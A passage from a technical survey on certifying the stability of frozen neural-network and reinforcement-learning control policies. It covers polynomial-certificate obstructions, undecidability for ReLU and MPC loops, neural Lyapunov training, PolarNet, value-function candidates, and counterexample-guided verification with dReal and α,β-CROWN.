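which is globally asymptotically stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. Stability follows from V = log(1 + x²) + y², whose rate of change is

−(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²).

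The impossibility proof, which also appears in Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), compares the values of a candidate function at two points on one trajectory. The equations have the solution y(t) = y₀e^(−t) and x(t) = x₀e^(−t)·exp(y₀(1 − e^(−t))). Starting from (k, k), the state reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time log k. With k = 10, it travels from (10, 10) to about (8103, 1) in 2.3 time units before it converges.

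A polynomial V grows at most like a power of k at the starting points but exponentially in k at the later points, so for large k it has increased along the trajectory. (If V does not depend on x along the line y = 1, the argument still works with starting points (k, ak) for another constant a.) The logarithm grows only linearly in k at the later points, so it avoids this problem. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) uses the same growth to rule out ratios of polynomials.

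This obstruction exists only far from the target. Within the unit disk, x² + y² decreases and is a certificate. On a ball of any radius r, the explicit solution gives exponential stability with μ = eʳ, so Peet's theorem provides a polynomial certificate for that ball too. An engineer who needs a certificate only over a bounded operating range can therefore still use a polynomial, though its degree may have to be high.

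Other systems lack a polynomial even locally. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a cubic example with integer coefficients, which they found with GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and checked in the proof assistant Lean. In polar coordinates it is

ṙ = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), θ̇ = r².

The radius grows in some directions and shrinks in others, and over a full turn the shrinking wins. A Lyapunov function must offset the growth by falling steeply with the angle. The function r²exp(−5 sin 2θ) does this, but Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no polynomial varies steeply enough with the angle, whatever its degree. They also exclude every function with a convergent power series at the origin. A ratio of polynomials succeeds:

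R = (x² + y²)·((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵.

The example does not contradict Peet's theorem, because its trajectories approach the origin more slowly than any exponential.

### Stability under a ReLU policy is undecidable

A larger family might contain a certificate where a smaller one does not, but Korda's 2022 paper shows that there can be no general rule for how large a family to search. Korda proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for systems xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bπ(xₖ) where π is a ReLU network and all the matrices, weights and biases are rational. This means that no algorithm finishes with the correct answer for every such system.

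The proof relies on an earlier result by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. They study systems of the form xₖ₊₁ = sat(Dxₖ), where sat limits each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. They show that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by encoding the machine's tape in the digits of the state. They then use Philip Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can determine whether a given Turing machine halts from every configuration.

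Korda converts saturation to ReLU units with the identity

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

The saturation function sat(z) equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Below −1 both units are off and the result is −1. Between −1 and 1 only the first is on, which gives z + 1 − 1 = z. Above 1 both are on, and (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1. A ReLU policy can therefore reproduce a saturated system with n state variables when A = 0 and B is the identity matrix. The policy's hidden layer has 2n units, half computing ReLU(Dx + 1) and half ReLU(Dx − 1), coordinate by coordinate. The output layer subtracts the second half from the first and then subtracts 1. The closed loop is then exactly sat(Dx), so an algorithm that decided stability for ReLU policies would also decide it for saturated systems, which is impossible.

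The difficulty comes from states far from the target. Near the target, the system is just xₖ₊₁ = Dxₖ, so the eigenvalues of D determine local stability. Blondel and colleagues prove that the global question stays undecidable even if some power of D is zero, in which case every trajectory that starts close enough to the target reaches it in at most n steps. Trajectories from farther away can take extremely long. For infinitely many n, some saturated system brings every state exactly to zero but needs more than 2ⁿ steps for at least one of them. The same is true with any other computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ.

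### The same result for model predictive control

In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, Löfberg (September 2026) extended the result to model predictive control (MPC), a widely used method that chooses each action by minimizing a cost over predicted future states. With a linear system, a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the policy is continuous and piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. MPC produces only some of these functions, so Löfberg had to show that the undecidable cases are among those it produces.

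One of his constructions looks a single step ahead. The system is xₖ₊₁ = 2Dxₖ + uₖ, and the controller minimizes ‖u‖² + ‖z‖², where z is the next state and each coordinate of z must lie between −1 and 1. Substituting u = z − 2Dx turns the cost into

‖z − 2Dx‖² + ‖z‖² = 2‖z − Dx‖² + 2‖Dx‖².

The best z is therefore sat(Dx), the point of the box closest to Dx, and this choice gives the undecidable system again. Another construction needs only three state variables and six inputs.

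Löfberg shows that restricting the question to a bounded region does not make it decidable. Every trajectory of sat(Dx) enters the box after one step and stays there, so deciding stability within the box is as hard as deciding it everywhere. The same holds for Korda's ReLU loops.

### What undecidability implies for the search

The main consequence is that no computable bound exists on the size of the certificate. Suppose someone could compute, from the weights, a polynomial degree that suffices whenever the loop is stable. For a fixed degree, whether a certificate exists on the box is a question about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. An algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides all such questions, though usually far too slowly for practical use. Applying it at the computed degree would decide whether the loop is stable, which no algorithm can do in general. The argument also applies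 if V is a ReLU network and the bound is on its number of neurons.

Every stable saturated system still has a polynomial certificate on the box, by the smoothing argument above, because these systems switch away from the target. A search that keeps raising the degree and checks each degree exactly will eventually find one. Blondel and colleagues give a simpler procedure that confirms the stability of every stable saturated system in finite time. It checks the eigenvalues of D, then computes the image of the box after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when the whole image lies strictly inside the box. If the system is unstable, neither procedure ever stops, and there is no computable bound on how long a user should wait before giving up.

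Continuous-time systems have the same limitation even without a neural network. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide the stability of an equilibrium from the coefficients of polynomial differential equations. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether small disturbances stay small, even for systems with only five state variables. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the corresponding result for cubic equations in sufficiently many variables. Their result covers both global asymptotic stability and local asymptotic stability, which concerns only some neighborhood of the target, however small.

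Fixing a small family of functions makes it decidable whether the family contains a certificate, but not necessarily easy to decide. Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake (2012), in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, proved that for cubic differential equations it is NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic Lyapunov function exists near the target. It is also NP-hard to decide whether the unit ball lies in the region of attraction.

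These are worst-case results about whole classes of systems. They do not rule out a proof for a particular frozen policy, and they do not show how often hard cases occur. In Korda's 2022 experiments, the semidefinite program certified every stable loop he generated at random, using only a quadratic V in the state and the neurons' outputs. He suggests studying average difficulty instead of the worst case. But his test loops combined linear systems with random, bias-free networks, so they are weak evidence about trained policies on nonlinear systems.

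### Interpreting a failed search

If a search finds no certificate, the policy may still be stable. The family may be too small, as polynomials are for the loop with a kink at its target. The method may also miss a certificate that the family does contain, because sum-of-squares conditions are sufficient for the Lyapunov inequalities but not necessary. Even a proof that the family contains no certificate, like the one that used the state (0, 1) for multiples of x₁² + x₂², does not rule out a certificate in another family.

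Evidence against the policy has to come from its trajectories. A second equilibrium, such as the one at 1.5 in the saturated scalar example, rules out global stability, and so does a cycle. An engineer can therefore look for equilibria and cycles while enlarging the certificate family. But this combined search cannot always succeed, because stability is undecidable for saturated systems. Blondel and colleagues conclude that some saturated systems are not globally stable but have no equilibrium or cycle away from the target, so both searches would run forever on them.

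## Training a neural Lyapunov function for a fixed controller

A neural network can represent functions that quadratics and low-degree polynomials cannot, so it is a natural choice for V when those families contain no certificate. The policy stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts the weights w of a second network, V_w.

### The hinge loss

Training starts with states x₁, …, x_N drawn from the region D, usually at random. For each one, the frozen policy and the dynamics give the next state F(xᵢ). The loss measures how badly V_w violates the decrease condition at these states:

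L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, V_w(F(xᵢ)) − V_w(xᵢ) + δ).

This is a hinge loss, named after the shape of max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and rises linearly for positive z. A state at which V falls by at least the margin δ ≥ 0 adds nothing to the loss. In continuous time, ∇V_w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ) replaces the difference. Because this version needs a gradient, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, built V from smooth tanh units instead of ReLUs. Their loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, has no margin but adds the terms max(0, −V_w(xᵢ)) and V_w(0)², which penalize negative values of V and a nonzero value at the target. They also trained the policy, but Dawson and colleagues point out that the same kind of loss works when the controller is already known.

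States that satisfy the condition don't contribute to the gradient. At a violating state, gradient descent changes the weights to lower V at the next state and raise it at the current one. In the two-variable linear loop from the second section, V = x₁² + px₂² has a single weight, p, and the change in V at (0, 1) is 4 − 0.75p. With δ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to p is −0.75 until the violation disappears. Starting at p = 1 with a step size of 1, p rises by 0.75 per step and reaches 5.5 after six steps. The loss is then zero and training stops.

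Freezing the policy saves some computation because a program can compute each F(xᵢ) once and reuse it throughout training. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes neural Lyapunov functions trained on on-policy data, which the current policy generates. In joint training, such data go out of date whenever the policy changes.

### Useless minima and margins

The Lyapunov risk has an unwanted minimum. The function that equals zero everywhere is never negative and never rises, so its risk is exactly zero, although it certifies nothing. One remedy is to choose a network that is positive whatever its weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use several such designs, including

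V(x) = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁,

where g is an ordinary network, ε is a small positive number and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This V is zero at the target and at least ε‖x‖₁ elsewhere, so only the decrease condition remains to be learned.

A positive margin δ requires V to decrease strictly, but no V can satisfy a constant margin close to the target. Because V cannot fall below zero, it cannot drop by δ from a state where its value is less than δ. The loss therefore stays positive at such states even for a perfect Lyapunov function. Long and colleagues instead use a proportional margin, which requires V to fall by a fixed fraction of its current value.

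Another option in continuous time is to replace the inequality with an equation. A designer can pick a positive function ω, such as ‖x‖², and train V to satisfy ∇V(x) · F(x) = −ω(x). If the error in this equation, called the residual, is smaller than ω at every state except the target, V decreases at all of those states. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) explains why the residual must be bounded relative to ω. For ẋ = −x and ω = x², it constructs a residual that never exceeds δ in size but shrinks only as fast as 1/|log|x|| near the target. With δ = 0.001, this residual is about a hundred times as large as x² at x = 0.001. If it has the wrong sign, V rises there, even though the error looks negligible over the region as a whole.

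### Convex in V, nonconvex in the weights

For a fixed policy, the set of valid Lyapunov functions V is convex, and the hinge loss is convex in the values of V. But a neural network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so the search over weights is not convex.

The loop with a kink at its target, from the previous section, gives a small example. Its certificate max(0, x) + 0.4·max(0, −x) is a network of the form

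V(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x),

with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.4. Swapping the two hidden units gives w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1, a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 1, which computes the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights gives w₁ = w₂ = 0, and V is then zero everywhere. Two valid points in weight space thus have an invalid point halfway between them.

Any network with interchangeable hidden units has this symmetry, so its loss generally has many separate minima. Gradient descent may also stop at points that are not solutions. Chang and colleagues call the landscape highly complex but found that gradient descent could quickly produce good Lyapunov functions. Unlike a failed convex search over coefficients, a failed training run does not show that the network was too small, because a different starting point might have succeeded.

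### Zero loss on a sample

In the single-weight example, training stopped at p = 5.5 because V decreased at the only sampled state, (0, 1). But V can certify the loop only if p is above 64/9. At the unsampled state (4, 3), V still rises from 65.5 to about 76.4.

Testing more samples tightens the bound on how much of the region can violate the Lyapunov conditions, but ruling out violations requires a verifier. If N states drawn uniformly and not used in training show no violation, then with 95 percent confidence, violations occupy less than about 3/N of the region's volume. Dawson and colleagues therefore describe zero loss as statistical evidence only. A region with a small volume can also be fairly wide. With a million samples, the bound is three millionths of the volume, but in four dimensions a box of that size can extend over about 4 percent of the range of every variable.

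### Where the gradient of V vanishes

In continuous time, some choices of V can be rejected without examining the policy. The rate of change of V is ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), which is zero wherever the gradient is zero. If a smooth V has a critical point away from the target, such as a local minimum, local maximum or saddle point, it therefore cannot strictly decrease there under any policy.

Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *PolarNet* how these points can cause joint training to go wrong. For example, V(x) = x² + sin²(πx) has its minimum at 0, but also a local maximum near x = 0.56 and a local minimum near 0.90, with mirror images on the negative side. Joint training rewards a policy for moving the state downhill on V, so a state that starts above 0.56 may settle at the minimum near 0.90. V never rises along any trajectory, so the hinge loss without a margin is zero at every state, including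 those not sampled, even though the closed loop now has a second stable equilibrium.

A frozen policy cannot adapt to a bad V in this way. With the same V and the fixed closed loop ẋ = −x, V rises from about 0.91 to 1.28 as the state moves from 0.90 to 0.56 toward the target. The loss is positive throughout that interval, and even a modest random sample will include states from it. More generally, if the fixed loop keeps moving at a critical point of V, V usually rises on one side of that point, so training receives a signal to remove the critical point. The signal is missing only if the fixed loop also comes to rest there. In that case the loop has a second equilibrium, and no V can certify a region that contains it.

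This problem arises only in continuous time, because the discrete-time condition compares V at two separate states and contains no gradient. If each step halves the state, the same V drops from 1.28 at its local maximum near 0.56 to about 0.67 at the next state. V still violates the discrete-time condition at other states, such as 0.90, but not because its gradient vanishes.

### The PolarNet architecture

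PolarNet is a network that cannot have a critical point away from the target. It has the form V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth map with a smooth inverse and Ψ(0) = 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of V is 2J(x)ᵀΨ(x), where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of Ψ. J(x) is invertible, so the gradient vanishes only where Ψ(x) = 0, which happens only at the target. V is positive everywhere else.

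Zhong and colleagues build Ψ from four layers, each of which splits its input into two parts, a and b. The layer leaves a unchanged and replaces b with exp(s(a))·b + t(a), where s and t are small neural networks and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. One can recover b from the output by subtracting t(a) and then dividing by exp(s(a)), so the layer is invertible even though s and t are not. The next layer transforms the part that this one left unchanged. The networks t have no bias terms, so Ψ(0) = 0.

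The restriction does not exclude any stable loop. Zhong and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a locally Lipschitz system has a Lyapunov function with a single critical point. If the function's Hessian at the equilibrium is invertible, the function can be written exactly as ‖Ψ(x)‖².

In their first experiment, they trained PolarNet and three earlier architectures to copy four given functions of two variables. All four fitted the function with a single minimum about equally well. On the three functions with several minima, the earlier architectures reproduced the extra minima, while PolarNet, as intended, produced only one and so fitted those functions poorly.

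The second experiment used an existing method to train a policy and a Lyapunov function together on a two-variable system with two inputs. With the method's original architecture, V developed several local minima, and simulated trajectories decreased V without reaching the target. When PolarNet replaced that architecture and the other settings stayed the same, the learned policy stabilized the system throughout the square under study. A similar test with another method gave a similar result. Zhong and colleagues designed these systems to provoke the failure, so the experiments show that it can happen but not how often it does.

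All of this concerns joint synthesis. Zhong and colleagues see no clear advantage for PolarNet over other architectures when certifying an existing system. This is consistent with the ẋ = −x example, where an ordinary hinge loss already penalizes the bad shape.

### Where training starts

Because the loss is nonconvex, the initial weights matter. In joint synthesis, the policy is more sensitive to them than V is. Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good policy from random weights, so they started it from the LQR solution for the linearized dynamics, while V could start from random weights. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also pretrains on an LQR solution, because training from random weights frequently fails for high-dimensional systems. For neural training in general, one convergence result in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation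 in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) requires a small initial distance from the solution.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli, writing in November 2026, explain the difficulty by the closed loop that a random policy creates. It may be unstable, and then there is no Lyapunov function for V to approach. Their method has three phases:

1. The policy network learns to imitate an LQR controller for 1,000 passes.
2. The policy is frozen while V trains against it for 500 passes with the hinge loss, so that V acquires a reasonable shape.
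3. Both networks train together for 500 passes and go to a verifier, and this phase repeats until the verifier accepts them or time runs out.

The second phase searches for V with the policy fixed, but the method can move on before V satisfies the conditions everywhere. On a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, the full method certified the training region, apart from a small neighborhood of the target, in 59 of 60 runs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli did not compare these runs with ones that skipped the second phase, so that phase's contribution is unknown.

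Their results also suggest that the form of V matters. On the pendulum, a plain network needed an average of 5.4 rounds of joint training and verification. A structured network, loosely similar to PolarNet, passed in the first round in all five runs, and its certified region had more than three times the area of the plain network's. But a neural V is not automatically the better choice, since a quadratic with fixed coefficients also passed in the first round every time and had a larger certified area than the plain network.

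Even with the policy frozen, an engineer can choose a good starting point for V. If the closed loop is differentiable at the target and its linearization is stable, the linear matrix equation from the first section gives a quadratic xᵀPx that decreases along trajectories near the target. Training can start from this quadratic plus a network whose output is initially close to zero, and then only has to correct V farther from the target.

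### Value functions as candidates

A policy that comes from reinforcement learning often brings another starting point with it. The training algorithm usually estimates a value function, the total cost that the policy will incur from each state:

J(x) = ℓ(x₀) + γℓ(x₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂) + …, with x₀ = x.

Here ℓ(x) is the cost of one step under the policy, and the discount factor γ makes later costs count less. With γ = 1, J is Massera's sum from the previous section and falls by ℓ(x) at each step. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives three requirements for an optimal value function to serve as a Lyapunov candidate: no discounting, a target that the state never leaves once it gets there, and a cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere.

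Reinforcement learning normally uses γ < 1. Since J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(F(x)), the change in J over one step is then

J(F(x)) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x)]/γ.

J decreases only where the immediate cost ℓ(x) exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) derives a similar condition for continuous-time systems with random disturbances, requiring the running cost to sufficiently outweigh the discounted value far from the target.

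The condition can fail even when the loop is stable. In the two-variable linear loop with the cost x₁² + x₂² and γ = 0.9, starting from (0, 1), J rises from 10.76 to 10.85 at the first step because the state's temporary growth raises the near-term cost. J then drops to 7.33 at the second step.

Discounting can also make an unstable policy optimal. Long and colleagues consider xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ with the cost x² + u². The optimal policy multiplies the state by a constant at every step, and this constant is below 1 only if the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.25, the state grows by about 22 percent per step, but the total discounted cost remains finite because the discount shrinks the costs faster than the growing state increases them.

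### Adding a residual and relaxing the decrease

Long and colleagues repair the value function in two ways. They add a learned correction, or residual, and they use the relaxed decrease condition from the second section:

(1/M)·[σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x),

where x₁, …, x_M are the next M states. The nonnegative weights σᵢ(x), which average at least 1, may depend on the state. If all M future values of V were at least V(x), the weighted average would be too. At least one of them must therefore be lower. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of lower and lower values, never more than M steps apart, and for a Lipschitz loop this is enough for asymptotic stability. In the example with γ = 0.9, J satisfies the two-step condition at (0, 1) with equal weights, since the average of 10.85 and 7.33 is below 10.76.

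When the weights do not depend on the state, the five-term sum from the second section generalizes to an ordinary Lyapunov function,

W(x) = c₀V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with cⱼ = (σⱼ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M.

One step changes W by the weighted average minus c₀V(x). This is negative because c₀ is the average weight, which is at least 1. Long and colleagues propose cⱼ = βʲ instead, for any sufficiently small positive β, but that formula is wrong in general because W approaches V as β shrinks, and V can rise from one step to the next.

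The relaxation complicates certifying a region of attraction, because V may rise temporarily and a trajectory can then leave a sublevel set before returning to it. A proof on a bounded region must therefore also show that the intermediate states stay where the condition has been checked.

For the scalar system, Long and colleagues compare tests based on linear matrix inequalities. The 2017 one-step test by Postoyan and colleagues certifies J plus a quadratic residual only for γ above 0.8090. The two-step version, with weights of 1.54 and 0.46, lowers this threshold to 0.6229. Longer horizons bring the threshold closer to the true value of 1/3.

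These numbers measure the strength of the tests and don't show that multi-step decrease is necessary. In a scalar linear loop that shrinks the state, every function px² with p > 0 decreases at every step. J has this form, so it is a one-step Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3, without any residual. At γ = 0.5, below both thresholds, each step multiplies the state by about 0.72 and J by about 0.52. The matrix inequalities cannot establish this because they contain the dynamics and the cost but not the policy's gain. An engineer with a frozen policy knows the gain and can check the closed loop directly.

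### Results for frozen reinforcement-learning policies

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues use the candidate

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where J is the value function that reinforcement learning produced and φ is a new network. The residual can add to the value part but not subtract from it. Another network outputs the weights σᵢ(x). Both train on a hinge loss that asks the weighted average to be at least 2 percent below V(x), while the policy and J stay fixed.

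One test system was a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy must swing it back and forth to build momentum. The other was a cart that swings up a pole and balances it. The policies came from three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC:

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | SAC, TD-MPC |
| Horizon M | 15 | 20 |
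| Sampled test states | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| States that satisfied the condition | 100% | 100% |
| Radius of the excluded ball around the target | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Training time | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

The PPO policy for the cart and pole is left out because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states. Long and colleagues exclude a ball around the target because such policies often bring the state close to the target but not exactly to it. Even a proof outside the ball would not show that the state converges to the target.

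The checks covered only sampled states, so these results are not proofs. If the pendulum states were drawn uniformly, violations could still occur in up to about 0.03 percent of the state space after 10,000 passes. That is strong evidence that the condition holds almost everywhere, even though nobody trained the policies with a certificate in mind. But V_w remains a candidate, and the sampled states do not establish a region of attraction.

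Long and colleagues used formal verification only for policies that they trained jointly with V. For those policies, they fixed the weights σᵢ in advance and looked at most three steps ahead. Going from one step to three enlarged the certified region from 42.87 to 89.59 for a pendulum, from 21.81 to 23.93 for path tracking and from 103.26 to 113.53 for a two-dimensional quadrotor, but verification took longer. A proof for the frozen policies would have to cover 15 or 20 consecutive steps of the policy network, along with the value function, the residual and the learned weights, which Long and colleagues describe as computationally challenging for existing tools.

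## Counterexample-guided loops and why they may never finish

A counterexample-guided loop takes the states where one candidate certificate fails and uses them as training data for the next. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. The loop may never finish, even when a valid certificate exists.

### One round of the loop

With a frozen policy, a round goes as follows:

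1. The learner adjusts V until the Lyapunov conditions hold at every state in a finite training set, for example by bringing the hinge loss to zero.
2. The verifier takes V, the policy and the dynamics and looks for a violation anywhere in the region.
3. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends. If it finds a counterexample, that state joins the training set and the next round begins.

Implementations differ mainly in how they use the counterexample. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) add several states near the counterexample, so that the network changes smoothly there instead of bending at a single point. They also cut the learning rate from 0.005 in the first round to 0.0001 in later ones.

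A full proof attempt takes a lot of computation, so many loops first search for counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes less. PGD starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, and returns any state that leaves the region to the region's edge. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use only PGD during training and call the verifier once training is over. They found the PGD counterexamples good enough to guide the learner. The final call to the verifier is still necessary because failing to find a counterexample with PGD does not prove that none exists.

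### How verifiers work

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a logical formula has a solution. Here the formula states that x is in the region and that V fails to decrease at x. If it has no solution, V decreases everywhere in the region. Functions such as sine and tanh require an interval-based solver such as dReal, which covers the region with boxes and computes an interval for each box that is certain to contain every value of the change in V there. If the interval lies below zero, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise dReal cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again.

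Mixed-integer programs suit ReLU networks. If a unit's input z lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1,

hold exactly when y = max(0, z). The solver maximizes the change in V subject to these constraints. A negative maximum is a proof, and otherwise the maximizing state is the worst counterexample. The number of on-off combinations can double with every unit, though, and Yang and colleagues point out that the dynamics must be piecewise linear or approximated by a piecewise linear function.

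Bound propagation, the method behind the tool α,β-CROWN, replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines that enclose it. For z between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how the tool works backward from the output and combines these lines into one linear function of the state that never exceeds the decrease V(x) − V(F(x)). A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, so the tool can compute it immediately. If the minimum is positive, the box is verified. If not, the tool cuts the box in two, and the lines fit each half more closely. After a cut at z = 0, for instance, max(0, z) is exactly 0 on one side and z on the other. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

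Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, timed dReal and α,β-CROWN on the same continuous-time systems:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |

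α,β-CROWN took seconds with two variables but 21 hours with four. A loop that needs ten rounds may require ten runs of about that length.

### Checking a sublevel set with a verifier that accepts only boxes

A region of attraction is normally a sublevel set of V, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Requiring V to decrease throughout a surrounding box B is often too strict. In the saturated scalar example from the first section, no V can decrease on all of [−2, 2], because trajectories that start beyond 1.5 diverge. Yang and colleagues instead check that every x in B satisfies

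[V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x) ∈ B] or V(x) ≥ ρ,

where κ > 0 sets the required rate of decrease. States outside the sublevel set satisfy the second alternative automatically. In the scalar example, this condition holds throughout [−2, 2] with V = x², κ = 0.01 and ρ = 2.2, which certifies all starting states between about −1.48 and 1.48. The verifier can finish a small box as soon as its bounds establish either alternative.

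The requirement F(x) ∈ B also allows the certified set to touch the edge of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ on the square [−1, 1]² with V = ‖x‖². The older approach certifies only the unit disk, while the new condition certifies the whole square. In continuous time a trajectory cannot jump, so instead of F(x) ∈ B it is enough to check that the motion never points outward on the relevant parts of the box's faces.

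None of this requires retraining. Yang and colleagues took policies and Lyapunov functions that another group had trained and, without changing either, certified larger regions for a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. For a cart and pole, their check took 129 seconds, compared with 448 for the original mixed-integer method.

The user of a frozen policy can also respond to a counterexample by lowering the level ρ until the counterexample lies outside the claimed region, instead of changing V. This makes the certified region smaller. Li and colleagues automate the choice of ρ inside the verifier, which adjusts the level as it finds counterexamples and keeps the boxes it has already finished.

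### A loop that approaches the answer forever

A counterexample-guided loop can fail to finish even with a perfect verifier and a learner that has to find only one number. One example is the two-variable linear system from the second section, whose closed-loop matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), with V = x₁² + px₂². This V is valid exactly when p > 64/9, or about 7.111. The search never finishes if the verifier always returns the state on the unit circle where V rises most and the learner then picks the smallest p for which V does not rise at any counterexample so far.

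The change in V is −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + (4 − 0.75p)x₂². Its largest value on the unit circle is the larger eigenvalue λ of the matrix with rows (−0.75, 1) and (1, 4 − 0.75p), and it occurs where x₁/x₂ = 1/(0.75 + λ). A counterexample with ratio r = x₁/x₂ rules out every p below

64/9 − (r − 4/3)².

Starting from p = 6, the loop produces these values:

| Round | Candidate p | Distance below 64/9 | Ratio r of the counterexample |
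|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.111 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 6.908 | 0.203 | 1.239 |
| 3 | 7.102 | 0.0090 | 1.329 |
| 4 | 7.11109 | 0.000019 | 1.33332 |

Whenever p is below 64/9, λ is positive, so r is less than 4/3 and the new p is also below 64/9. Every candidate is therefore invalid, and the loop never ends. The distance from p to 64/9 shrinks quickly, to roughly 0.23 times the square of the previous distance, but never reaches zero. The limit p = 64/9 would also be invalid, because V would stay constant for one step from (4, 3).

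The learner causes the problem by choosing a value on the edge of what the counterexamples allow. If it requires V to fall by at least 0.01‖x‖² at each counterexample, the candidates are 6, 6.932 and 7.138, and the verifier accepts the third. This works because some certificates in the family meet that margin, but a user generally can't know in advance that they do. Cutting-plane learners avoid the edge by choosing a candidate well inside the set that the counterexamples still allow.

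A designer who could change the policy could have ended the search in the first round by switching to u = −0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂. Under that policy, V is valid for every p above 5.76, so the rejected candidate p = 6 would have been a certificate.

### When there is no certificate to find

The loop cannot succeed if the region is too large or the certificate family is too small. Yang and colleagues had the first problem with a two-dimensional quadrotor when they required V to decrease over the whole box. PGD found counterexamples throughout training, because that requirement makes sense only if the box lies inside the region of attraction. Joint training can in principle enlarge the region of attraction until it contains the box, but a frozen policy fixes the region of attraction, so the user has to require decrease over a smaller region.

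Some learners can detect that a family contains no certificate. A learner that solves linear inequalities for V's coefficients stops when the inequalities contradict each other. For multiples of x₁² + x₂², the single state (0, 1) is enough to produce a contradiction. But a contradiction may never appear. If the family in the table allowed only p ≤ 64/9, it would contain no certificate, yet after any finite number of the table's counterexamples, the learner would still have some p just below 64/9 to try.

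When a neural learner fails to find a certificate, the failure gives even less information, since training can fail for other reasons. If the small family contains no certificate, a designer with a frozen policy can only try a larger one. A designer who can change the policy could instead keep the small family and change the closed loop to suit it, as the extra term −2x₂ did for x₁² + x₂² in the second section.

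### Repairs that cause new violations

When V is a neural network, changing its weights to fix one counterexample also changes its values elsewhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, note that further training can create counterexamples in parts of the region that have already passed. Limiting the number of stored counterexamples, as Li and colleagues do, can make this worse, because a later candidate can fail again at an old counterexample that was dropped from the list.

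Freezing the policy removes one reason the loop may never finish. In joint training, a change to the policy changes the next state, which can bring back a violation that the learner had fixed. But joint training can also change the policy to repair a violation that changes to V alone cannot remove without causing others.

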